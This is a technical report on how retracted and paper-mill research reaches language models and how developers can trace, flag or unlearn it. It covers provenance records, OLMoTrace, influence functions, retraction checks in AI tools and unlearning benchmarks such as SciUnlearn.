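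Every option for handling papers that are merely suspect does some harm to sound research. Deleting everything that the example detector flags would remove 5 per cent of the sound papers, and a real detector would not remove them evenly across countries and topics. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 36 per cent of cancer papers from China, against 2 per cent from the United States. It also flagged 22 per cent of papers on stomach cancer, which is more common in China. Removing those papers could leave a model with less information about diseases that mainly affect people outside the West.

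Some of the difference between countries is probably real, because many known paper-mill customers work in China. Scancar and colleagues also argue that their classifier doesn't simply penalise Chinese authors' English, because 90 per cent of the paper-mill papers it missed were from China, compared with 47 per cent of all the papers in the validation tests. This is weak evidence against bias. Half of the test papers came from the paper-mill lists. If few of the genuine papers were Chinese, as in the training set, then roughly nine in ten of the paper-mill papers were, and a classifier that missed paper-mill papers at random would produce about the same 90 per cent. With so few genuine Chinese papers in the tests, false alarms about them would also have been hard to detect.

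Labelling suspect papers as fraudulent would be worse than deleting them, since a model might repeat the accusation about authors who did nothing wrong. A more careful policy is to delete a paper only when it shows at least two independent signs of fraud, such as a duplicated image and an impossible average, and to give less weight to papers with a single sign. The developer should also check how many papers this would remove from each country and subject. A high citation count is not a good reason to keep a paper, since paper-mill cancer studies receive twice as many citations as genuine ones, according to a preprint listed by Retraction Watch.

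## Tracking retraction status from the publisher to the model's answer

A filter checks a corpus once, but journals keep retracting papers after a model is finished. To act on a later retraction, a developer has to know which documents came from the retracted paper, which models were trained on them, and which search systems still hold a copy.

### What the record has to hold

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, which version it is and what has happened to it since. In an invented example, a journal publishes a paper in March 2023 reporting a fabricated trial in which an extract of valdora, a fictional plant, lowers blood pressure. The table shows what a developer would need to record about its copy of the paper.

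| Field | Entry for the valdora trial | Use after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DOIs of the article and its preprint | To match the document to a retraction list |
| Version | Published article, March 2023 | To tell the original from a corrected or republished version |
| Source | The publisher's licensed archive | To know who should send updates |
| Collection date | 14 May 2024 | To know which notices came too late to appear in the copy |
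| Status history | No notice in May 2024, retracted in October 2025 | To know when the developer could have acted |
| Training runs | One run, in which the paper appeared twice | To know which models learned from it |
| Derived texts | One summary and 12 practice questions | To find text that repeats the finding without the DOI |

Developers can use one language model to turn papers into summaries or exercises for training another. These texts have no DOI of their own, so each needs a link to the paper it came from. The retraction status field needs dates because journals occasionally reinstate a retracted paper.

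Records for the 38.8 million scientific documents in Dolma would need only about 8 gigabytes of storage, assuming 200 bytes per record. But the developer has to create the records when it collects the documents, before software converts the documents to plain text and drops the identifiers.

### From the journal to a user's question

In May 2024 the publisher sells its archive, including the valdora trial, to an AI developer. In June the developer's crawler also copies the preprint from a university website. Software converts both to plain text and drops the preprint's DOI, and a language model writes the summary and the practice questions. The developer trains a chatbot on all of these texts and releases it in June 2025. The journal retracts the trial in October. In February 2026 a user asks whether valdora lowers blood pressure, and the chatbot answers that a clinical trial found it does.

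The retraction could have failed to reach the chatbot at several points. The publisher updates its website and informs the databases that index the journal, but it may not inform the AI developer. If the developer does receive the notice, it can use the journal article's DOI to find the licensed copy but not the preprint. A developer that finds both may still overlook the summary and the practice questions. Deleting all these texts would keep the finding out of the next model's training data but would not change the chatbot's weights.

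If the chatbot searches for documents before it answers, its search index may contain a copy of the paper from before October 2025. Even if the index is up to date, the model may summarise the paper and leave out the label.

### Who has to be told

NISO's recommended practice covers notifications as well as labels. Publishers should send machine-readable notices to the databases and long-term archives that received the paper. They should also consider telling preprint servers and university archives. Companies that host journals online should send the notice and the updated paper to "any recipients of the original publication", through the same channels they used for the original.

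An AI developer that licensed the archive is arguably one of these recipients. But AI developers are not on NISO's list of interested parties, which includes publishers, libraries and readers. The committee now responsible for the standard has members from publishing, database and licensing organisations but none from an AI developer, according to NISO's *CREC Standing Committee* page. The standard is also voluntary.

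NISO defines 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper, of which eight are essential. A link between the paper and its retraction notice is essential, but the reason for the retraction is only recommended. A developer that wants to keep papers like the Golden Rice trial therefore cannot count on receiving the reason in machine-readable form. NISO also warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean that no such concern exists.

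Some cases remain difficult even for a publisher that follows the standard. If a journal has closed and nobody has taken responsibility for its archive, there may be no way to issue a notice. A publisher that takes over a journal may be unable to edit the old files. When more than three papers share one notice, the title gives only the number of papers and the reason, so software has to follow the links to identify them. Retraction Watch reports that COPE wants notices for large batches to state that the paper belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. Readers may learn little from such a notice about whether a particular finding is false.

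Whether a publisher tells an AI developer about later retractions probably depends on their contract. No public contract appears to require this, although most contracts are confidential. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, which follows deals between scholarly publishers and AI companies, notes that no standard terms had emerged and lists the handling of retractions as an unresolved question. Guidance for researchers from the University of Edinburgh also calls this unclear.

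A useful clause would require the publisher to send a list of newly retracted DOIs at fixed intervals, and the developer to update its search index within a few days and remove the papers before the next training run.

Contracts that let an AI product consult publishers' content when a user asks a question could avoid part of the problem. A panel convened by CHORUS, an organisation that works on access to research, called this "runtime access" and contrasted it with one-time training deals. With runtime access, the product can direct the user to the publisher's current version. In the valdora example, a chatbot with this access could have found the October notice in February.

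### Searching the corpus for matching text

A developer with poor records may have to work backwards from an answer to the documents behind it. One way is to search the training data for passages that the answer repeats word for word. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added a tool for this, OLMoTrace, to its public chatbot (Ai2, 2025). The tool works with Ai2's open Olmo models.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. An index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Starting from each token of the answer, the software looks up the longest passage that also occurs in the corpus. It discards passages contained in longer ones, then ranks the rest by

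chance score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the share of the corpus made up by that token. A passage of five tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus scores 10⁻¹⁰. A passage of three rare tokens, each one in 100,000, scores 10⁻¹⁵ and ranks higher, although it is shorter. The software keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer and shows up to ten documents containing each.

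A match proves that the words are in the training data, so the model could have learned them there. Liu and colleagues caution against treating the matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Many matches are only loosely relevant. When GPT-4o graded the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, the first document shown averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. In November 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 about himself and got a partly false biography, for which OLMoTrace showed documents that shared phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him.

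The matching words may also surround a conclusion without stating it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86 per cent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent were in its decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches. The merged passage may not occur anywhere in the corpus, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), so an investigator should open the matching document before drawing conclusions.

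Finding no match doesn't rule out a paper as the source, since a model can restate a finding in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Similarly, if the valdora paper reports "a reduction in systolic pressure" and the chatbot answers that valdora "helps with hypertension", an exact search won't link the two.

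OLMoTrace could work for any model, but running it requires the complete training data. Outside researchers therefore could not use it on a closed model, though the company that owns the model could do so internally.

### Estimating each document's influence

The other approach is to estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. An influence function estimates how the model's predictions would have changed if a document had been missing from training, without retraining the model.

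The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a text shows how the model's penalty on that text would change if each weight changed slightly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document),

where *g* is a gradient and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the penalty curves as the weights change. A high score means that training on the document should have made the answer more likely.

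The simplest approximation leaves out *H* and compares the gradients directly. Suppose a model has two weights, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). A document with the gradient (2, 1) scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. One with the gradient (1, −1) scores 0, because the changes it causes in the two weights have opposite effects on the answer and cancel out. Better approximations estimate *H*, which nobody can calculate in full for a large model. For a model with 1.38 billion weights, *H* would contain nearly two billion billion numbers.

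The formula assumes that training has brought the penalty to a minimum, which rarely happens with language models. It also scores each document separately. If twenty paper-mill articles make the same claim, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they taught the model the claim.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores identify the right documents. They trained small models like GPT-2 with and without the sentences that expressed a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether three influence methods picked out those sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

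Earlier results are also mixed. In tests on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the 500 highest-scoring documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. An ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar, an influence method, at finding passages that stated a fact.

Influence functions may still correctly identify the passages that most affect an answer, because those passages need not state it. For example, training on papers about similar plants could make a model more likely to generate the claim that valdora lowers blood pressure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact narrows in larger models.

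Computing time remains a serious limit on influence methods. *STRIDE* (2026) introduced a faster method and tested it on models with up to 1.38 billion weights. The analysis took 9.9 hours for the largest model, which had trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Some competing influence methods were too slow to finish. By comparison, OLMoTrace searches about 250 times as much text in seconds.

Researchers already use influence functions on open models, mainly to find which kinds of text matter. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that added up the influence scores of many documents to find where a model's social reasoning came from. A high score for a retracted paper is a reason to suspect that the paper contributed to an answer. Proving this still requires training models with and without the paper, and the scores can help researchers choose which other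 documents to remove in that experiment.

### Checking papers when the model answers

A developer can check the papers that an answer cites without knowing where a claim came from. Software can extract each reference, find its DOI and look it up in a current list of retractions. If a cited paper is on the list, the software has to deal with the sentence that cites it as well as the reference, because deleting only the reference would leave the retracted finding in the answer without any sign of its source.

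Search systems can make the same check before they pass papers to the model, and either leave out retracted papers or include them with a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues consider either approach suitable for research tools, but argue that general chatbots should sometimes show retracted papers because people may want to study the papers' history or methods.

The academic librarian Aaron Tay compared the two approaches in tests of research tools. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, he recommends leaving retracted papers out by default, as the search tool Scopus AI does. If a tool includes one, he writes, ordinary software should add the warning so that the model cannot omit it. Two of the tools he tested, scite assistant and Primo, summarised retracted papers without a warning even though their own records marked the papers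 as retracted.

His results also depended on how well known the retraction was. Ai2 Scholar QA mentioned the retraction of a widely discussed 2020 paper on mentoring, possibly because other articles in its results had criticised the paper. It gave no warning about another 2020 paper, which a journal had retracted with little publicity. Undermind warned only about the obscure paper, because its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record for the famous one did not. Deep-research tools from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, found both retractions. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but they show why a tool should check a retraction list instead of relying on labels or discussion in the documents it finds.

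If a model has already learned a retracted paper's finding, leaving the paper out of search results also removes the warning that might have corrected the model's answer. The system could instead withhold the paper but give the model the retraction notice with a short description of the finding.

#### Nine free tools tested on 15 retracted articles

Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots or search assistants, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were made for research. The researchers took the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted articles from Retraction Watch's records as of 23 May 2025. Thirteen of these 15 articles were medical.

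They asked five questions about each article:

1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same topic.
3. Summarise the article, given its title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

On each of the first three questions, a tool failed if its answer included the retracted article without a warning. The researchers asked each question twice and counted an article as handled correctly only if the tool answered all five correctly.

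| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | In an overview without warning (of 15) | Rating changed when repeated (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The best tool, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of the 15 articles correctly, or 53 per cent. With so few articles, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30 to 75 per cent, so its lead over Claude means little. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the six general tools, which succeeded in 36 of 90 attempts, and the three research tools, which succeeded in none of 45.

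The zeros may exaggerate how badly the research tools did, because a tool that failed only the question about why an article was retracted would also score zero. But these tools also did poorly on overviews, which is what researchers use them for. SciSpace included a retracted article without a warning in more than half of cases. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that their owners seldom synchronise with retraction records, although the study could not establish the cause.

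A low error count in the overviews doesn't necessarily mean that a tool recognised the retraction, because a tool also passed if it never found the article. When the researchers later tested the tools on unretracted articles, the tools found the right one in up to 90 per cent of cases. These were newer versions of the tools, so the figure may not apply to the original test. ChatGPT 4 generated the keywords for the first two questions, which may have favoured the ChatGPT models.

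The researchers tested a tenth tool, OpenEvidence, separately because it covers only health care. It did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles.

The study measured complete products. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a chatbot may combine a model with web search, hidden instructions and filters, and that outsiders cannot tell which of these produced an answer. ChatGPT 5's score therefore does not show how many retractions its model had learned. Companies also sometimes change their products without announcing it, so the scores apply only to the free versions of mid-2025. To investigate a later complaint, a company would need a log of the model version and the documents retrieved for each answer.

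#### Uploaded PDFs

Many tools let users upload a paper and ask for a summary, which bypasses any retraction check in the search system. A PDF downloaded before the retraction contains no warning. It may have a small "Check for updates" button that links to the paper's current status, but the user has to click it.

Tay uploaded a retracted paper to several tools, including Google's NotebookLM, ChatGPT with OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a summary. None mentioned the retraction. They also didn't mention it when he uploaded a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page, unless he asked whether the paper was retracted.

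A better label alone would therefore not solve the problem. Tay recommends that the tool extract the DOI from an uploaded PDF, look it up and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the file contains no notice. A company with a downloaded copy of the Retraction Watch database could do this without sending the user's file to anyone else. A scanned paper or a preprint may lack the journal's DOI, in which case the tool would have to match the title and authors.

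#### Claims without a citation

All these checks work only if there is a paper to look up. Suppose the chatbot answers, "Valdora extract can modestly lower blood pressure", without searching or citing anything. The software then has no DOI to compare with the retraction list, so the sentence reaches the user unchanged.

Requiring the chatbot to add a citation would not reliably help. It might cite a review that repeats the retracted finding, and the review would pass this check just as it passes a corpus filter. The software could follow the review's references to the valdora trial, but it would have to work out whether the review's conclusion depends on that trial or is also supported by sound ones.

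Software can also check the claim itself, as Alber and colleagues did with their knowledge graph, but their method flagged many harmless passages. Developers could also make the chatbot search before it answers any medical question. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, searching helped when it returned the correct account, but there may be no correct account of valdora to find. If the retraction notice does not mention the finding, a search for "valdora" and "blood pressure" could miss the notice and return older articles that state the finding as fact.

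## Removing a retracted claim from a trained model

If a model has learned a retracted claim and no check stops the claim from reaching users, the developer can try to change the model. This is called unlearning when the aim is for the model to behave as if it had not learned certain material. The table lists the main options, starting with the most expensive.

| Option | What the developer needs | What it can achieve |
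|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the papers | The corpus, a list of the papers and a full training run | No influence from the listed papers, but other texts may still teach the claim |
| Replaying training from a saved state | Detailed logs and a copy of the model from before it reached the first listed paper | The same as retraining, often at nearly the same cost |
| Training on corrections | Many texts that explain what was wrong, and a fine-tuning run | A corrected answer that can mention the retraction |
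| Approximate unlearning | Questions about the claim and a short fine-tuning run | A lower probability of the unwanted answers |
| Editing a single fact | The claim as one short sentence | A change to that sentence, often with little effect on related answers |

### Retraining as the standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only one thing, matching a model retrained from scratch without a listed set of documents. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same corpus give different weights. The comparison is therefore between two ranges of possible models:

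distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ *τ*.

The distance can measure differences in weights or in answers, and *τ* is the largest difference allowed. Unlearning is exact if the two ranges are identical and approximate if they are only close.

By this standard, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the fictional plant valdora has not unlearned the fabricated trial. Its weights may still contain the finding, and a model retrained without the trial would probably respond differently. Yoon and colleagues call such changes suppression or refusal, which can be useful but need different tests from unlearning.

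### Replaying training from saved states

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In principle they can go back to a checkpoint from before the model reached a retracted paper and repeat the rest of the training without it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that does this exactly. It requires the developer to have kept:

- the identifiers of the documents in every batch, in order;
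- the random seed, learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and step number for every batch;
- the points at which the software combined several batches into one change;
- a checkpoint from before the first affected document, including the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight;
- the exact software versions, settings and type of chip.

During the replay, a dummy text with zero weight replaces each deleted document, so everything else happens in the original order. The result matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The log for the largest model took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

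Computing time is the larger problem. If the deleted documents appear at *m* random points in training, the expected share of training to repeat is about

*m* ÷ (*m* + 1).

Removing one random document by replay means repeating about half of the training, and removing 20 means repeating 95 per cent. For the roughly 12,200 retracted papers estimated to be in Dolma, the share would be over 99.9 per cent. In a test that deleted a random 5 per cent of the data, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

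Deleting documents used late in training requires less retraining than deleting earlier ones. In one experiment, it required repeating only 41 per cent of the steps. A developer could therefore put papers from journals with a poor record near the end of training, although text that comes last may have a stronger effect on the finished model.

All the experiments used a single chip and continued training existing models, so they do not show that exact replay works for a large model trained on thousands of chips. Exact replay also cannot work for a model whose developer did not keep the logs.

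An exact replay also does not guarantee that a fact is gone. Abdullah X deleted 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and the model's preferences between right and wrong answers to the deleted questions hardly changed. The model may have barely learned those answers, a possibility that can't be ruled out because nobody had tested it before the training.

Developers can also use checkpoints for approximate unlearning. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tested a shortcut: applying standard unlearning methods to an earlier checkpoint, then adding the resulting change in weights to the final model. On a Llama model with a billion weights, this usually worked worse than applying the same methods directly to the final model.

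### The forget-and-retain objective

Most approximate methods fine-tune the model on two sets of questions and answers. The forget set *F* contains the unwanted answers, and the retain set *R* contains answers that the model should keep. In its basic form, the training minimises

average over *F* of ln *p*(*a* | *q*) + *λ* × average over *R* of −ln *p*(*a* | *q*),

where *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *a* after question *q*. The second term is the ordinary training penalty. The first is the same penalty with its sign reversed, so it rewards the model for making the unwanted answer less likely. The number *λ* sets how much weight the retained answers get.

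If the probability of an unwanted answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term falls from −0.11 to −2.30. If the probability of a retained answer falls by the same amount, the second term rises from 0.11*λ* to 2.30*λ*. With *λ* = 1 the two changes cancel, so forgetting a false claim does not lower the total if the model also forgets an equally well-known true one.

#### Gradient difference

Gradient difference applies this objective directly. At each step, the software calculates the gradient of the ordinary penalty on some forget questions and on some retain questions. It then changes the weights by

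new weights = old weights + *η*(*w*_f *g*_forget − *w*_r *g*_retain),

where *g* is a gradient, *η* is the learning rate, and *w*_f and *w*_r are the importance given to forgetting and retaining. The plus sign raises the penalty on the unwanted answers, and the minus sign lowers it on the retained ones.

Suppose a model has two weights, with *g*_forget = (2, 1) and *g*_retain = (2, −1). If *η* = 0.1 and forgetting and retaining are equally important, the weights change by 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2). The first weight affects both answers in the same way, so its two updates cancel. Only the second weight, which affects the answers differently, changes. If a false claim and a true one depended on exactly the same weights in the same way, this method could not separate them.

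The forget term has no lower limit, because ln *p* keeps falling as *p* approaches zero, so training can keep damaging the model long after the answer has become unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on the forget term alone soon produced gibberish. In the paper's smallest test, forgetting peaked at the sixth step and then got drastically worse.

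#### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treated the unwanted answer as rejected and left out the preferred one. Their method compares the current model with the original through the ratio

*r* = current probability of the answer ÷ its original probability,

and minimises

(2/*β*) × average over *F* of ln(1 + *r*^*β*),

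where *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each step moves the weights in the same direction as the forget term of gradient difference, but multiplied by

*W* = 2*r*^*β* ÷ (1 + *r*^*β*).

At the start *r* is 1, so *W* is also 1. With *β* = 0.3, *W* is 0.67 once the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.22 once it has become a thousand times less likely. The pressure weakens as the answer becomes less likely, so the damage happens more slowly. As *β* approaches zero, *W* stays near 1 and this advantage disappears. Developers usually add the retain term here too.

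Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model they had fine-tuned on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, only their method with the retain term produced answers statistically similar to a retrained model's while largely preserving the model's other abilities. This is easier than removing a retracted finding, because the researchers knew every training text about those authors.

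### SciUnlearn

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests these methods on real papers. One of its three parts contains 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion.

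The researchers split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. They trained a model to forget one set and then tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claims, its scores on both sets should have fallen.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected ones. "Preference" means negative preference optimisation with the retain term. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

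| Model and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Claims from cited papers | Other content of the same papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 80.3 | 56.0 |
| Preference on set 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 55.2 |
| Preference on set 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 58.4 |
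| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 92.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 64.7 |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 96.6 | 63.4 |
| Preference on set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 80.5 | 51.1 |
| Preference on set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 96.3 | 56.4 |

Applying gradient difference to set 1 cut OLMo's score on that set by 43 points but its score on the reworded questions by only 6, so the model had mostly stopped giving particular answers to particular questions.

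Training OLMo on set 2 instead lowered both scores substantially, which looks more like removal of the claims. But the score on claims from cited papers, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell by 19 points. The listed settings also differ between the two runs, with retaining weighted three times as heavily as forgetting in the first but only 1.25 times as heavily in the second. Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in wording, since on set 1 a looser measure based on shared words fell by only 12 points, while exact matches fell by 33.

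Negative preference optimisation sharply lowered both of Llama's scores, but training on set 1 also reduced its MMLU score from 64.8 to 51.1 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent on that test, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

The lowest scores also don't show that a model has cleanly forgotten the claims. The true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions each offer two options, so a model that knew nothing about the claims should get perhaps a third of all the questions right by guessing. Llama scored only 1.8 per cent, so it must have learned to avoid the expected answers or to write them differently.

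The computer science part of the benchmark shows how this can happen. After OLMo was trained with gradient difference to forget set 1, it got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, more than it would by guessing. It answered all 101 questions in the other set correctly. With only two answers available, making "true" less likely makes "false" more likely, so the method can teach the model to deny a statement it was meant to forget.

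#### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers used OLMo to check the questions and dropped claims with fewer than two valid question formats, so they kept questions that OLMo could already answer. Its high starting scores therefore do not measure how often it repeats retracted findings. Llama did nearly as well on set 1 without this advantage, so many of the questions may be answerable from their wording or from general knowledge, in which case there is less to unlearn.

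The researchers tried to rule this out. OLMo's average penalty was 0.24 on benchmark text from Dolma and 3.88 on text from papers published in 2025, which it could not have learned from. This supports the idea that OLMo had learned the content of the Dolma papers, but selecting questions it could answer would also lower the 0.24 figure. The researchers also tested ten multiple-choice questions with the options in every possible order. OLMo answered 94.6 per cent of these variants correctly before unlearning and 47.5 per cent afterwards, so it had not simply learned to prefer an option's position.

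The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers trained the models on the retracted set. The text refers to training all the weights, while a table caption refers to LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains a small number of added weights. The discrepancy probably matters little to the main conclusion. In the computer science part, gradient difference on set 1 left OLMo's score on set 2 at 88.2 per cent with LoRA and 87.1 per cent with full training, both close to the original 89.2 per cent.

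More importantly, the benchmark has no model retrained without the retracted papers, so nobody knows what score successful unlearning should produce. The benchmark also selects papers because they were retracted, without checking whether each claim is false.

### Why a claim is harder to remove than a paper

Many other texts can repeat a retracted paper's claim. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of listed documents, and reserves "unlearning" for removing the influence of everything in the training data that teaches the same thing. If a developer untrains only the valdora trial, reviews that repeat its finding can still teach the model that valdora works.

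Methods designed for the narrower task can fail at the wider one. Triantafillou and colleagues describe experiments with corrupted training data in which methods worked when given all the corrupted examples but failed badly when given only some. They also cite work in which gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation moved probability from the forbidden answer to paraphrases of it. This is to be expected when an objective lowers the probability of one wording without specifying what should replace it.

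Repetition also makes a claim harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to forget certain details. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20 per cent for both frequent and rare biographies. But when it was asked to complete a biography from its opening, it was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the frequent ones. Larger models retained even more of the details they had been trained to forget.

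Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 7B with real facts, such as countries' capitals. They counted how often each pair of names appeared together in Dolma, and the model forgot rare facts faster and more completely. In SciUnlearn's computer science part, papers whose claims faded from the model's answers to both sets of questions also tended to have fewer citations. A widely cited retracted finding is therefore probably harder to remove, and a model is also more likely to have absorbed it.

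The other difficulty is deciding which related statements to remove along with the claim. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone removing the claim that valdora lowers blood pressure would likewise have to decide whether to remove the advice not to combine it with blood-pressure drugs. The model can reconstruct the claim if too little is removed, but removing too much erases sound knowledge about the plant, the disease or the drugs.

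### Editing one fact or training on corrections

A developer can also replace a claim instead of removing it. Editing methods look for the parts of a model that connect a subject with a particular answer and change only those. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, one of the best of these methods, with changes such as raising the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit. It performed poorly, and the edited models often picked up one aspect of the new claim but did not use it consistently in related tasks.

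Those tests inserted false facts, and a true correction might be easier to insert. But editing requires a replacement answer, which few retracted findings have. The lung-disease trial has one in its corrected analysis. If a fabricated study was the only research on a question, nobody knows the right answer.

Training texts that correct the claim can express that uncertainty by explaining that a trial reported an effect, that the journal retracted the report for fabricated data, and that no sound evidence has replaced it. Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that such texts should be varied and consistent, since these features led models to adopt planted facts. Their method also needed ordinary web pages in the training data and a marker at the start of each invented document. Without these, models mentioned the planted fact when answering unrelated questions. A model trained on corrections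 might likewise mention the valdora retraction when asked about other plants.

Correcting in this way all 12,200 retracted papers estimated to be in Dolma would take about 12 billion tokens of text, assuming a million tokens per paper, the low end of what Slocum and colleagues typically needed. That is only 0.4 per cent of Dolma, but far more than the papers themselves contain. A developer could start with the findings that the model repeats and that could do the most harm.

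The experiment with false capitals showed that a correction can fix a model's direct answers without fully repairing the decisions that depend on them. A test of the correction should therefore include related tasks as well as direct questions.

### Forgetting or warning

A model that has forgotten a retracted claim cannot warn users about it. If a user asks about valdora, the model may say it has no information. If the user then uploads an old copy of the trial, the model may accept the finding because it has no knowledge that would cast doubt on it. A model that had learned of the retraction could warn the user in both cases.

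Thelwall's tests showed that ordinary training rarely produces this second kind of model. A correction would have to mention the finding and its retraction together, so that the model gives the warning when asked about either.

A model trained on thousands of corrections might start to call sound papers retracted, especially those by authors with other retracted work. Developers should test for this with unretracted papers by the same authors. When a paper was retracted over consent or authorship, developers should state the journal's decision in the correction without calling the finding false.

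Forgetting a retracted claim is a better goal when there is nothing useful to tell the user about it. If a paper mill produced several obscure claims about one molecule, a model that has never learned them could answer that it knows of no good evidence. A warning is more useful for a prominent finding that users are likely to come across elsewhere.

Scores such as SciUnlearn's cannot distinguish these outcomes. An exact-match test gives the same score to "I don't know", "valdora raises blood pressure" and "the journal retracted that trial", because none of them is the original answer. A better test would count each kind of reply separately and mark the second, which invents the opposite claim, as a failure.

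Training a model to answer "I don't know" may hide the claim without removing it. After Krishnan and colleagues trained their small models this way, the models could still complete the biographies with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers think this was partly because the phrase was new to these models, so larger chatbots may respond differently.

### Whether only full retraining can work

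If the developer kept no logs from the original training, it is reasonable to think that only retraining from scratch can guarantee that particular papers have no influence on a model. None of the approximate methods tested on SciUnlearn comes close to guaranteeing this.

Exact removal doesn't always require full retraining. If the developer prepared for it, a replay can produce the same model as a specified rerun without the retracted papers. Another approach trains separate models on separate parts of the corpus and combines their answers, so only the models trained on a deleted document need retraining. Abdullah X cites this as a way to reduce the cost. Like replay, it saves little if the retracted papers are spread across the whole corpus.

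Retraining is not always sufficient either, because a model can learn the same claim from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a model would have given the same answer without the documents listed for removal, then correctly untraining them leaves the model as it is. A developer who wants to remove the claim itself also has to find the other texts, or add enough contradicting text to outweigh them.

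If the goal is only to keep users from receiving the claim as fact, the developer may not need to match a retrained model. A well-tested correction could be enough, and would be much cheaper. The developer should test it with new wordings, in other languages, and on quantised versions of the model, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The tests should be repeated after any further fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which each of these changes brought back information that a model had apparently forgotten.

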